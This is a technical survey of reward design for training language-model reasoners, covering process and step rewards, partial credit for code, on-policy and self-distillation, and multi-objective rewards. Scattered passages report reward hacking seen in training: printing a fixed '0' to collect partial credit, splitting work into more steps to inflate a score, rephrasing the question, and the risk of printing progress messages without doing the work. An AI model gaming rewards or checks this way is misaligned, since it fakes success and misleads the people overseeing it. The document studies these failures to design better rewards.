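With ten tries, the standard error here is about 0.22, too large to trust a change of −0.1. Setlur and colleagues therefore trained a verifier to predict progress, using completions from many points in many solutions. With a small budget, it was better to cover more solutions, and with a large budget, to complete each solution more often. The method depends on resuming an attempt from the middle. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) notes that this is easy with text but not with a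 robot, which a trainer can't reset at will.

Using the student as its own prover doesn't help, because outcome training already rewards steps according to the student's own advantages, and adding them again only makes the update larger. A very weak prover fails from almost everywhere and a very strong one succeeds from almost everywhere, so neither one's success rate distinguishes good steps from bad ones. When Setlur and colleagues used a strong prover's chance of success as the reward, rather than the change in that chance, the student only rephrased the question.

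A convenient way to get a prover of intermediate strength is to let the student try K times and count a success if any try is correct. If the student succeeds with probability Q after a step, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K. The table compares a bad step, after which the student succeeds 10% of the time, with a good step, after which it succeeds 30%.

| Tries by the prover | Chance after the bad step | Chance after the good step | Difference |
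|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

In experiments that used the scores to search for answers, K = 4 tries worked better than 2 or 32. The best K is larger for a student that rarely succeeds. If the student's chance of success is exactly zero after both steps, no K helps, and the prover has to be a different model.

The prover does not have to be stronger than the student. In reinforcement learning with students of 2 and 9 billion parameters from Google's Gemma family, the better prover for both was the 2-billion model as it was before the training. But the prover does have to rank steps roughly as the student's own chances of success would. A prover that can carry out an advanced method might reward a first step that the student could never follow up.

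In experiments by Setlur and colleagues, training with progress rewards needed five to six times fewer samples than training with outcome rewards alone, and final accuracy on competition mathematics was more than 7 percentage points higher. They counted training iterations, so the saving does not include the completions needed to train the verifier. On problems that the starting model had failed in 256 attempts, the progress-trained model solved substantially more than the outcome-trained model. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the outcome-trained model did worse than the starting model.

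In a later blog post, Setlur and Kumar explain that this happens because outcome training makes the solutions the model has already found more likely, so it tries fewer alternatives. They limit the claim to short attempts, narrow training data and right-or-wrong rewards, and argue that outcome training can discover new strategies under better conditions. The experiment therefore shows that progress rewards can widen a model's search, but it doesn't rule out that outcome rewards could too.

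### Step rewards from outcome labels

A fixed verifier becomes less reliable as the student changes, and collecting new completions from every step is expensive. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, introduced a method called PRIME that updates its grader during training with nothing but outcome labels. It gives every token a reward of

$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

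Here π_φ is a language model that serves as the grader, π_ref is a reference model, and y_<t is the text before token y_t. Cui and colleagues used β = 0.05. With that value, if the grader gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the token's reward is about +0.035.

The token rewards in an attempt add up to a score for the whole attempt. The trainer adjusts the grader so that this score is high for correct attempts and low for wrong ones. No one labels individual tokens, but the grader can only get the scores right by raising the probability of tokens that tend to appear in correct solutions. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) supplied the theory behind this and found that adding step labels to the grader's training brought no further improvement.

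In PRIME, each token's reward is the change in a running score, so the rewards have the form of potential-based shaping. But the running score is not zero at the end and the grader keeps changing, so the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy does not apply. PRIME also keeps the ordinary outcome reward and sums the advantages computed from the two kinds of reward.

Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with outcome rewards alone on a 7-billion-parameter model. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps, and its final training reward was 6.9% higher. After 240 steps, the average score over seven mathematics and coding benchmarks was 41.0% with PRIME and 36.9% with outcome rewards alone. These results used an algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of the others. With GRPO, the gain was smaller, from 36.1% to 37.8%.

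PRIME helps more with credit assignment than with groups in which every attempt fails. Its grader learns from the difference between correct and incorrect attempts, and these groups have no correct attempts to compare. The grader could still score them using what it learned from other problems, but Cui and colleagues filter out problems whose success rate is outside a middle range, so the hardest ones are never used in the update.

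### Crediting the correct start of a failed solution

Work in 2026 returned to the first mistake, where Lightman's labellers had stopped. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Save the Good Prefix* that step scores are noisy and hard to interpret, while the position of the first error is definite and can be tested with benchmarks. They found that 88% of 3,000 failed attempts began with at least one correct step, and that on average the first 34% of the steps were correct.

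They also tested whether these beginnings are useful. On 8 of the 30 questions in a 2025 AIME set, a model failed all 32 attempts but found the answer when it continued from the correct part of one. This is suggestive, but the continuations had more chances. A question with 32 failed attempts can supply 32 beginnings, and 32 continuations from each make up to 1,024 further tries. A fair comparison would give the model as many new attempts from scratch.

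The method uses a process reward model to find the first step that scores below 0.8. In a failed attempt, tokens before that step get a value of 0.5 and tokens from that step onward get 0, while every token of a correct attempt gets 1. The trainer then subtracts the group's average. Suppose four attempts all fail and each goes wrong a third of the way through. The average value per attempt is 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.17, so tokens in the correct beginnings have an advantage of +0.33 and the rest have −0.17. GRPO with an outcome reward would give every token in this group an advantage of 0, so the group would provide no training signal.

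Liu and colleagues also proved that in a simplified tree of reasoning steps where correct paths are rare, outcome rewards need on the order of 2^H/H attempts for H steps, while their rewards need about H. For a 20-step problem, ignoring constants and logarithms, outcome rewards need about 52,000 attempts and theirs need 20. As in the corridor with 20 pairs of doors, this reduction depends on having someone who can identify the wrong step.

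In practice the gains were much smaller. On three models from the Qwen family, average accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks was 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than with GRPO. With 128 attempts per AIME problem, the lead was between 2.5 and 6.6 points. Two other methods used the same kind of information. One blended the average step score into the final reward and did worse than plain GRPO on all three models. The other gave failed attempts a final reward based on their share of correct steps and did worse than plain GRPO on two. Both methods combine the step scores into one number, so a mistake gets the same advantage as the correct steps before it.

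Rahman and colleagues found much the same. Of the four methods they tested, adding the share of correct steps to the final score was the worst, partly because the model learned to split its work into more steps. The best method took the usual advantage and set it to zero wherever it would punish a correct step or reward an incorrect one. Where the trainer applies the information seems to matter as much as having it. But setting advantages to zero can't help a group in which they are all zero already, and the method of Liu and colleagues is clearly better there.

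Two methods use step judgements more cautiously. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses step scores only to compare attempts that had the same outcome, so the outcome remains the dominant signal. *CausalOPD* (2026) keeps the verified beginning of a solution fixed and trains the model only on a corrected continuation. If the final answer is wrong but the checker finds no faulty step, CausalOPD discards the attempt because the checker must have missed an error.

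### Partial credit for finished attempts

A trainer can also wait until the end and reward a near miss. For code, the usual partial-credit reward is the share of tests passed. If a problem has K tests and s_k is 1 when program y passes test k and 0 otherwise, the two common rewards are

$$R_{\text{pass}}(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(y), \qquad R_{\text{bin}}(y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } R_{\text{pass}}(y) = 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

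Four programs that pass 0, 3, 3 and 7 of ten tests all score 0 if a program must pass every test to earn reward. Scoring them by the fraction of tests passed gives GRPO different rewards to compare. PRIME scores code this way, so even its outcome-only baseline had partial credit on code problems.

The share of tests passed does not measure how close a program is to being correct. Li and colleagues point out that a brute-force program can pass most tests without using the idea the problem requires, while a nearly correct program with one small bug can fail most of them. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that on 53% of the problems in one dataset, a model already passed more than 90% of the tests at least four times out of five. Easy tests then dominate the score because there are so many of them. Wang and colleagues give a test less weight if most attempts pass it or if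 many other tests are about as hard, and they add a separate reward for passing every test. They report gains over right-or-wrong rewards, whereas Li and colleagues found no lasting benefit from using the unweighted share of tests passed or a simpler reweighting.

Partial credit can also depend on how far a program gets. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), a program that fails completely scores −10, and each milestone it reaches, such as loading the data, adds 0.1. The program prints a message at each milestone. A separate copy of the model inserts the code that prints these messages, because the model in training could otherwise learn to print them without doing the work.

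Scoring how close a model is to a known answer gives a more continuous reward. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies rewards based on the log probability that the model assigns to a reference answer after its own reasoning. If better reasoning raises this probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the reward rises by about 4.6, although the model would still almost never produce the answer. Such a reward works even if the model never succeeds, but somebody has to supply the reference answer, and the model can assign it a high probability for bad reasons.

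All these rewards break the rule that the potential must return to zero at the end, and the damage can be greatest on hard tasks. *Agnostics* (2025) describes a trial in which a program earned 1 for passing all tests and 0.2 for running without an error but giving a wrong result. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard problem is correct 2% of the time, and 60% of the wrong programs run without an error. Its expected reward is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.6 × 0.2, or about 0.14, while a program that only prints "0" always earns 0.2. If the honest attempt were correct half the time, its expected reward would be 0.56. The models in the trial learned to print fixed strings such as "0", and they solved fewer problems than a comparable model trained without the partial reward.

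## The case for grading every token

Supervision can be finer than a score for each step. A second language model can grade each token of an attempt by computing how likely it would have been to write that token itself. This method requires no step labels, test cases or specially trained grader.

### How a teacher grades an attempt

In on-policy distillation, the model in training is the student and the grading model is the teacher. The student first writes an attempt at a question x. The teacher then reads the attempt without writing anything. At each position t, it computes the probability it would have given to the student's token y_t after the same question and the same preceding text. The reward for that token is

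$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where π_T is the teacher and π_θ the student. The trainer uses this reward as the token's advantage and updates the student as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.02. The reward is log 0.02 − log 0.2, or about −2.3, and the update makes the token less likely. If the student gave another token 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the reward is about +1.4. The reward is zero when the two probabilities are equal. The formula doesn't depend on whether the final answer is correct, so the student can learn from a group of attempts that all failed.

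Averaged over everything the student might write at one position, the reward is minus the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose the two tokens above are alternatives at the same position, and a third token has the remaining probability, 0.7 for the student and 0.58 for the teacher. The divergence is then 0.46 − 0.14 + 0.13, or about 0.45. It is zero only if the two models give every token the same probability, so a student that maximises this reward learns to imitate the teacher.

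"Reverse" means that the average uses the student's probabilities, not the teacher's, so a token that the student never writes never earns a reward, even if the teacher gives it a high probability. Bowen Zhang (2026) also points out in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* that a negative reward makes the student's token less likely without indicating what should replace it. Some versions avoid this problem by comparing the two models' probabilities for many candidate tokens at each position.

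Grades for individual tokens can show where a response went wrong. *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), a blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows a small student model answering a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The answer is zero because the ice cubes melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. A much larger teacher model gave the worst grades to tokens that began a misleading line of thought. It hardly penalised the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it.

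### Why the student writes the attempts

In ordinary distillation, the teacher writes the solutions and the student learns to reproduce them. This also provides a signal at every token, but only on text that the teacher would write. Once the student makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from a situation it has not seen in training, and it makes further mistakes. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves occur in positions that a novice rarely reaches. In on-policy distillation, the teacher grades text that the student writes, including what the student writes after a mistake.

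Zhang's distillation survey traces the idea to DAgger, an algorithm from 2011 in which a learner acts and an expert then shows what the learner should have done in each situation it reached. The survey also lists recent models whose developers report using some form of on-policy distillation, including Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4.

### What it saves

Thinking Machines tested on-policy distillation on mathematics. It first trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to imitate a larger model's solutions to 400,000 problems. The trained model scored 60% on the 2024 AIME. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 problems with four attempts each. Thinking Machines estimated that getting the same gain from more imitation would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation. The estimate is 9 times if the larger model's solutions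 already exist, and 30 times if the computation needed to generate them is included.

The comparison is rougher than these figures suggest. Thinking Machines estimated the result of the longer imitation training by extending the trend to about 2 million problems, and took the reinforcement learning result from the Qwen team's report. The Qwen team's figures are more direct. Its model started at 55.0% on the same test and reached 67.6% after 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or 74.4% after 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation.

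Neither comparison includes the cost of creating the teacher. In its own run, Thinking Machines used Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the student's base model, as the teacher, but calculated the cost as if the teacher had 32 billion parameters. The teacher was therefore the same size as the student and had already been trained to do what the student was learning.

In a second experiment, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps, while the reinforcement learning had taken 70. Because distillation also worked with shorter attempts and smaller batches, it used 50 to 100 times less computation overall. Thinking Machines attributes much of this to token-level grades carrying more information, but it also says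 that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for good strategies. The copy didn't have to search because the teacher had already found the strategy.

In another run, the student made 5,120 attempts at a single question about a limit, and its AIME score came close to the teacher's. The student learned how the teacher reasons in general from the token grades, whereas an outcome reward would have tended to make it memorise the answer.

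### When there is no better teacher

For a task far from the training data, there may not yet be a model that can solve it and produce solutions a student model could copy. Developers of the strongest models face this problem most often because they have no stronger model to use as a teacher.

But the teacher does not have to be a larger model. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 79%. With the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, the score recovered to 83%, and the model kept its new knowledge. A teacher can help because it has a skill the student has lost, as in this case, or because it has information the student lacks.

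This is the basis of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues introduced in January 2026. The model attempts a question x and receives feedback f, such as an error message. The same model then acts as the teacher, grading the attempt with the feedback in its prompt. The loss is the reverse KL divergence from before, summed over the positions of the attempt:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\text{stopgrad}\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

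The "stopgrad" makes the trainer treat the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Without it, training could also bring the student's and teacher's probabilities together by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

For example, Hübotter and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It wrote a correct one, and the feedback was "Don't include n," which didn't specify which part of the code to change. With this feedback in its prompt, the model gave most of its original answer the same probabilities as before, but it gave a lower probability to the part that sets the end of the range.

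Whereas GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, SDPO's advantage for a candidate token v at position t of attempt i is

$$A_{i,t}^{\text{SDPO}}(v) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f_i, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

The advantage can differ at every position and for every candidate token, including tokens that the student did not write. If the feedback makes the model's probability for one token fall from 0.6 to 0.06 and its probability for an alternative rise from 0.1 to 0.7, their advantages are about −2.3 and +1.9. The update then makes the mistake less likely and a replacement more likely. To save memory, the trainer can grade only the 100 most likely tokens at each position and treat the rest as one.

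The teacher can drift because it is also the model being trained. When it used the student's latest parameters, training eventually broke down, and the best accuracy on a coding benchmark was 36.1%. A teacher frozen at the start of training gave 48.8%, and one whose parameters slowly tracked the student's gave about 50%.

### SDPO on code

The main test used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems from 2025. When a program failed, the feedback included information such as the type of error and the input that caused it. If another attempt at the same problem had succeeded, the teacher also received the successful program. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts.

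Hübotter and colleagues trained on all 131 problems, using half of each problem's tests, and then evaluated the model on the same problems with the full set of tests, so these scores do not measure performance on new problems. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and testing. After 200 steps, SDPO had lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on unseen problems by 2.5 percentage points, while GRPO had raised it by 3.7. On the training problems, SDPO was ahead at 80 steps, where the original comparison ended, but GRPO overtook it after about 160. With Olmo-3-7B, SDPO kept its lead on the training problems, but accuracy on unseen problems fell by 9.9 points.

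SDPO therefore learns a given set of problems quickly, which is useful if the goal is to solve those problems. But the 7.6-point lead is not evidence that it produces a model that is better at programming in general.

Hübotter and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter. Averaging SDPO's token advantages into one number per attempt removes the fine credit assignment but keeps the information from the feedback. This version still beat GRPO but did worse than the full method. After 60 steps, feedback from running the program alone gave 39.9%, a correct program from the same group alone gave 42.6%, and both together gave 48.3%. Adding the failed attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered the score to 44.5%, because it biased the teacher towards what the student had already written.

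The model also has to be good enough to use feedback. SDPO's lead over GRPO was small with the smallest Qwen3 models and grew with model size, and with the older Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO. This is a limitation on tasks far from the training data, where a model may not understand its own error messages.

### SDPO with only right or wrong

Hübotter and colleagues then tested SDPO without error messages, on science questions and a tool-use test where the environment reported only whether an attempt was correct. For each failed attempt, they gave the teacher a successful attempt at the same question. Averaged over two models and five subjects, SDPO's best accuracy within five hours of training was 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO.

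Most of SDPO's lead over GRPO came from one model in one subject. In chemistry, Olmo3-7B reached 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. GRPO did better in biology with both models, and in tool use with Olmo3. SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, with fewer repeated calculations and fewer uses of "wait" and "hmm". Shorter answers make the model cheaper to run, but Adhinarta and colleagues found that training on one subject usually reduced accuracy in the others.

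In this setting, SDPO has the same limitation as GRPO. If every attempt at a question fails, there is no successful attempt to put in the teacher's prompt. SDPO can extract more from a rare success than GRPO does, but it still needs a first success unless the environment provides some other feedback.

### SDPO on problems the model almost never solves

Error messages are available before a model's first success, so Hübotter and colleagues tried using them to find a first correct solution. They chose nine LiveCodeBench questions on which Qwen3-8B's pass@64 was below 0.03, so fewer than about one in 2,100 attempts succeeds. They trained a separate copy of the model on each question, updating it after every 16 attempts, and measured how soon it first found a solution.

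Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs. Sampling repeatedly from the unchanged model succeeded in 41.5%, and a long conversation that kept earlier feedback in the prompt succeeded in 35.6%. SDPO was the only method to solve one of the questions, which it first did on attempt 321. On 19 questions chosen with a looser cutoff (pass@64 below 0.5), the success rates were 78%, 72.3% and 68.4%, in the same order.

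The teacher could not solve most of these questions either. On 78% of them, the model's initial accuracy was zero even with feedback in its prompt. The teacher could still improve the student, because recognising that a line caused an error is easier than writing the whole program. Many such small corrections can lead to an answer that neither could have written at the start.

This is the best evidence that SDPO can help with unsolved tasks, but it comes from only nine questions, so the lead of 11.7 percentage points over repeated sampling amounts to about one question. Hübotter and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of the three methods solved, so the trial doesn't show how often SDPO would make progress on questions that none of them solve.

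### Showing the teacher a full solution

If someone has already written a solution, the teacher's prompt can include that instead. Zhao, Xie and colleagues call this On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD) in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026). The reward is the same as at the start of this section. On competition mathematics, OPSD matched or beat GRPO with one 1,024-token attempt per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to about 16,000 tokens each.

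Many of the largest disagreements between teacher and student were about style. Words such as "wait" and "therefore" received far stronger grades than mathematical content, and Zhao and colleagues had to cap the grades to keep training from collapsing. They also warn that a teacher can't give useful grades if the problem is so hard that the teacher doesn't understand the solution.

The reference solution may not have contributed much. Qwen3 models can answer directly or, in thinking mode, reason at length first. Zhao and colleagues had the student answer directly and put the teacher in thinking mode. Adhinarta and colleagues found that removing the solution barely changed the teacher's probabilities, and that thinking mode accounted for much more of the gain than the solution did. If so, the student mainly learned a way of reasoning that the model already had.

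### Learning from written criticism

Feedback can also come from a critic who explains what went wrong. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (February 2026), Song, Chen and colleagues studied criticism that is available during training but not when the model is used. Ordinary reinforcement learning over a whole conversation teaches a model to revise its answer after criticism, but they found that it did little to improve its first answer. They proposed two ways to do so.

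In one, the model writes an attempt, reads the criticism and writes a revision. The trainer then makes good revisions more likely as a response to the question alone. The advantage of revision i is

$$A_i = R(y_i^{\text{revised}}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(y_j^{\text{first}})$$

where R is the reward and N the number of attempts. The choice of baseline matters. Suppose four first attempts all fail and all four revisions succeed. Comparing the revisions with each other, as GRPO would, gives each an advantage of zero. Comparing them with the first attempts gives each an advantage of 1. The blank group thus becomes informative, provided that the criticism leads to at least one success.

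SDPO grades the model's original attempt, mistakes included, while Song and colleagues train on a new text that the model wrote with help. The model may be very unlikely to write that text without help. A standard statistical correction for this mismatch made training unstable, so they left it out and accepted some bias.

In the other method, the model learns to predict the criticism itself. Given a question x, an attempt y and a criticism c, the trainer adds the loss

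$$-\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)$$

to the usual reinforcement learning objective. This works even if no revision ever succeeds, since every criticised attempt supplies a text to predict. Nothing in the loss directly improves the answer. Song and colleagues argue that predicting criticism teaches the model to represent aspects of the task that rare rewards don't reveal, and they support this with an analysis of a simplified model early in training.

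The table shows first-attempt accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B. The training and test puzzles come from the same family, while the mathematics results use separate training problems.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | Learning from revisions | Predicting criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
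| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

The gains were large on puzzles and small on mathematics. Learning from revisions worked much less well when Song and colleagues replaced the criticism with a one-sentence verdict of correct or incorrect. But the critic was Qwen3-235B, which has nearly 30 times as many parameters as the student. A critic this large can pass on knowledge as well as point out errors, so the experiment doesn't solve the problem of the missing teacher. Criticism from people or software would come closer to solving it.

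*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) later combined the two approaches for agents. Its analysis suggests that showing the feedback to the teacher is not enough, so the model also learns to predict how the environment will respond to its actions. Each kind of training made the other more effective.

### A better teacher can still lower the reward

All forms of self-distillation assume that moving the student towards a better teacher improves the student. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, proved in June that this assumption can fail for the losses used in SDPO and OPSD. Their example for reverse KL has three possible answers, one excellent, one mediocre and one bad. The last two columns show the probabilities after a small update (step size 0.1) under reverse KL and under the loss they propose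 instead.

| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | After reverse KL | After the proposed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.063 | 0.075 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.386 | 0.410 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.551 | 0.515 |
| Expected reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.256 | 0.280 |

The teacher is better on average, yet the update towards it lowers the student's expected reward from 0.275 to 0.256. Reverse KL responds to ratios. The student gives the mediocre answer nine times the teacher's probability, so the update reduces that answer sharply, and most of the freed probability goes to the bad one. In general, for a small step of size η, the expected reward J changes by

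$$\Delta J \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\!\left(r,\ \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_T}\right)$$

so it falls whenever the answers that the student favours more than the teacher does tend to have high rewards.

The proof concerns a single idealised update. If the teacher in this example stayed fixed and training continued, the student would eventually match it and earn 0.325. In SDPO, however, the teacher changes with the student, so an early decline may not correct itself. Measurements by Adhinarta and colleagues suggest that this problem also occurs in practice. They compared training updates with the direction that would raise the reward on unseen problems. With Qwen3 models, updates from SDPO and OPSD were less well aligned with this direction than updates from GRPO, and often pointed away from it. They also proved that the updates would point in this direction if the teacher raised the probability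 of correct answers and left everything else in proportion, which a model with a hint in its prompt evidently does not do.

Agrawal and colleagues identify another weakness, which is that SDPO and OPSD grade each token only by how much the student and teacher disagree at that position. An early token with little disagreement can still lead to a position where they disagree badly. In a two-step example, adding the later disagreement to the grade of the first choice raises the expected reward from 1/3 to 2/5. But the example doesn't show that this change raises reward in general. The teacher earns only 1/3, and the student does better because it learns to avoid a choice after which it can't imitate the teacher. If the reward had been for that choice, the same change would have lowered the expected reward to 1/5.

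Their remedy, DistIL, changes both parts of the method. It replaces reverse KL with forward cross-entropy, which weights each token by the teacher's probability:

$$-\sum_v \pi_T(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})\,\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A small step on this loss moves the student's probabilities in a straight line towards the teacher's, as the last column of the table shows. If the teacher's expected reward is higher by Δ, the student's rises by about ηΔ. The guarantee holds if the student is flexible enough to move in that direction and the update doesn't change which situations the student encounters. The trainer can also estimate this loss from examples of what the teacher would write next, without knowing the teacher's probabilities, so a human expert could serve as the teacher.

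The other change is to count some of the later disagreement against each token. DistIL did better with this change in a test on materials science, but neither Thinking Machines nor Hübotter and colleagues had found a clear benefit from giving tokens credit for later grades under reverse KL.

On the science questions, DistIL averaged 76.1% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 73.0% for SDPO and 71.1% for GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, it solved 48.2%, compared with 46.7% for SDPO and 40.5% for GRPO. The LiveCodeBench evaluation again used separate tests but not separate problems.

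The most relevant trial for distant tasks used 738 hard mathematics problems, chosen so that the base model would almost never solve them, including some that Qwen3-4B had failed in all of 512 attempts. The teacher model received reference solutions, and the evaluation used different problems. GRPO left Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME unchanged at 50.3%, because it had no correct attempts to compare. SDPO reached 49.6%, OPSD 51.5% and DistIL 55.3%. With Qwen3-8B, GRPO again stayed at the starting score of 66.9%, while DistIL reached 71.1%. Agrawal and colleagues report the best result within the first 100 steps of each run, which favors methods whose accuracy fluctuates. The gains also depended on having reference solutions to the training problems.

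## The case for several signals, and how to combine them

The rewards in the previous sections mostly measure progress towards one goal, usually a correct answer. Developers often want several things at once, such as an answer that is correct, short and safe to act on. These goals can conflict, and some researchers argue that no single number can represent them all.

### Goals that one number can't express

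Silver and colleagues would combine several goals in a weighted sum, but Vamplew and colleagues reply that this limits which compromises an agent can learn. Suppose a model can answer in three styles. A reckless style scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a timid style scores 0 and 1, and a balanced style scores 0.4 on both. If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the reckless style gets a total of w, the timid style gets 1 − w, and the balanced style always gets 0.4. Since either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, no choice of weights gives the balanced style the highest total, even if it is the only style the developer would accept.

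Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards help an agent adapt when priorities change, because it can learn about goals before they matter. If it sees only the total, it has little information to use when that change comes. They point out that animals have separate drives, such as hunger and thirst, whose relative importance depends on the animal's state. They accept that one reward could be enough for some abilities, including imitation.

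A single reward can fail even when there is only one goal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied rewards that depend only on the current situation and action, and not on what happened earlier. One of their tasks requires an agent to choose each of two actions in exactly one of two situations. In a simplified version, the agent walks through two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. It must press each colour once, in either order. If the buttons pay r₁ and b₁ in the first room and r₂ and b₂ in the second, then

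$$(r_1 + b_2) + (b_1 + r_2) = (r_1 + r_2) + (b_1 + b_2)$$

The left side is the total reward for the two acceptable walks, and the right side is the total for the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable walks therefore can't both get more reward than the unacceptable ones, whatever reward each button gives.

Miura (2023) showed in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that two rewards with minimum levels solve this problem. Suppose each blue press adds 1 to the first reward and subtracts 1 from the second, and the agent must total at least 1 on the first and at least −1 on the second. The first minimum rules out pressing red twice, and the second rules out pressing blue twice. Miura proved that enough rewards with minimum levels can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, as long as no acceptable policy behaves the same as an unacceptable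 one.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked when a single Markovian reward can rank all policies in the same order as a more complex objective. They proved that, for an objective combining average scores on several goals, such a reward exists only if the objective amounts to a weighted sum of those scores. Except in trivial cases, this rules out giving some goals strict priority over others, maximising the worst score, and maximising one score once another has reached a threshold.

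For the worst-score case, suppose a model tosses a coin before each attempt to choose between the reckless and the timid style. It averages 0.5 on both goals, so its worst average is 0.5, compared with 0 for either style alone. But any single reward gives this model the average of the two styles' rewards, so it can't rank the model above both styles.

Skalse and Abate also proved that a Markov reward generally can't express the usual forms of risk aversion, such as preferring a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. A single reward also can't express an instruction like "always be able to return to the start" in every environment, because the instruction concerns what the agent could do, not only what it does.

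### How much of this applies to language models

The button task becomes easy if the reward can depend on history, since the second room can then give a reward of 1 for pressing the other colour. Abel and colleagues excluded such rewards, partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly. For a language model, however, the current situation already includes the whole text so far, so a program that grades a finished attempt can apply any formula to it, such as taking the lower of two scores. The lower score is 0.4 for the balanced style and 0 for the other two, so the balanced style ranks first, which the weighted sum could not achieve.

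Skalse and Abate acknowledge a similar exception for risk. If attempts branch and never rejoin, one can design a second reward whose total is any chosen function of the first reward's total. They object that designing it takes detailed knowledge of the environment. This objection is weaker when a grader can wait until the end of an attempt, add up the rewards and transform the sum.

Letting the reward depend on history does not help with goals about averages over many attempts, such as refusing at most 1% of harmless requests. Skalse and Abate's standard is demanding, though, because the reward has to rank every policy correctly. If only the best policy matters, then for any deterministic policy there is a reward that makes it optimal. Skalse and Abate reply that training rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters too.

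A trainer can also pursue such goals by changing the weights as it goes. Skalse and Abate suggest following the gradient of any smooth objective U that depends on the average scores J₁ to J_k. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla U = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\partial U}{\partial J_i}\,\nabla J_i$$

so each update is a weighted sum of ordinary reinforcement learning updates. If U is the product of accuracy and safety, and the model averages 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on safety, then safety gets a weight of 0.8 and accuracy 0.2. The weights even out as safety improves. The trainer does have to record the scores separately to know what the weights should be.

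One score per attempt can therefore express most of what developers ask of a single answer, but it may still be a poor training signal because GRPO discards some of its information.

### Adding the rewards together

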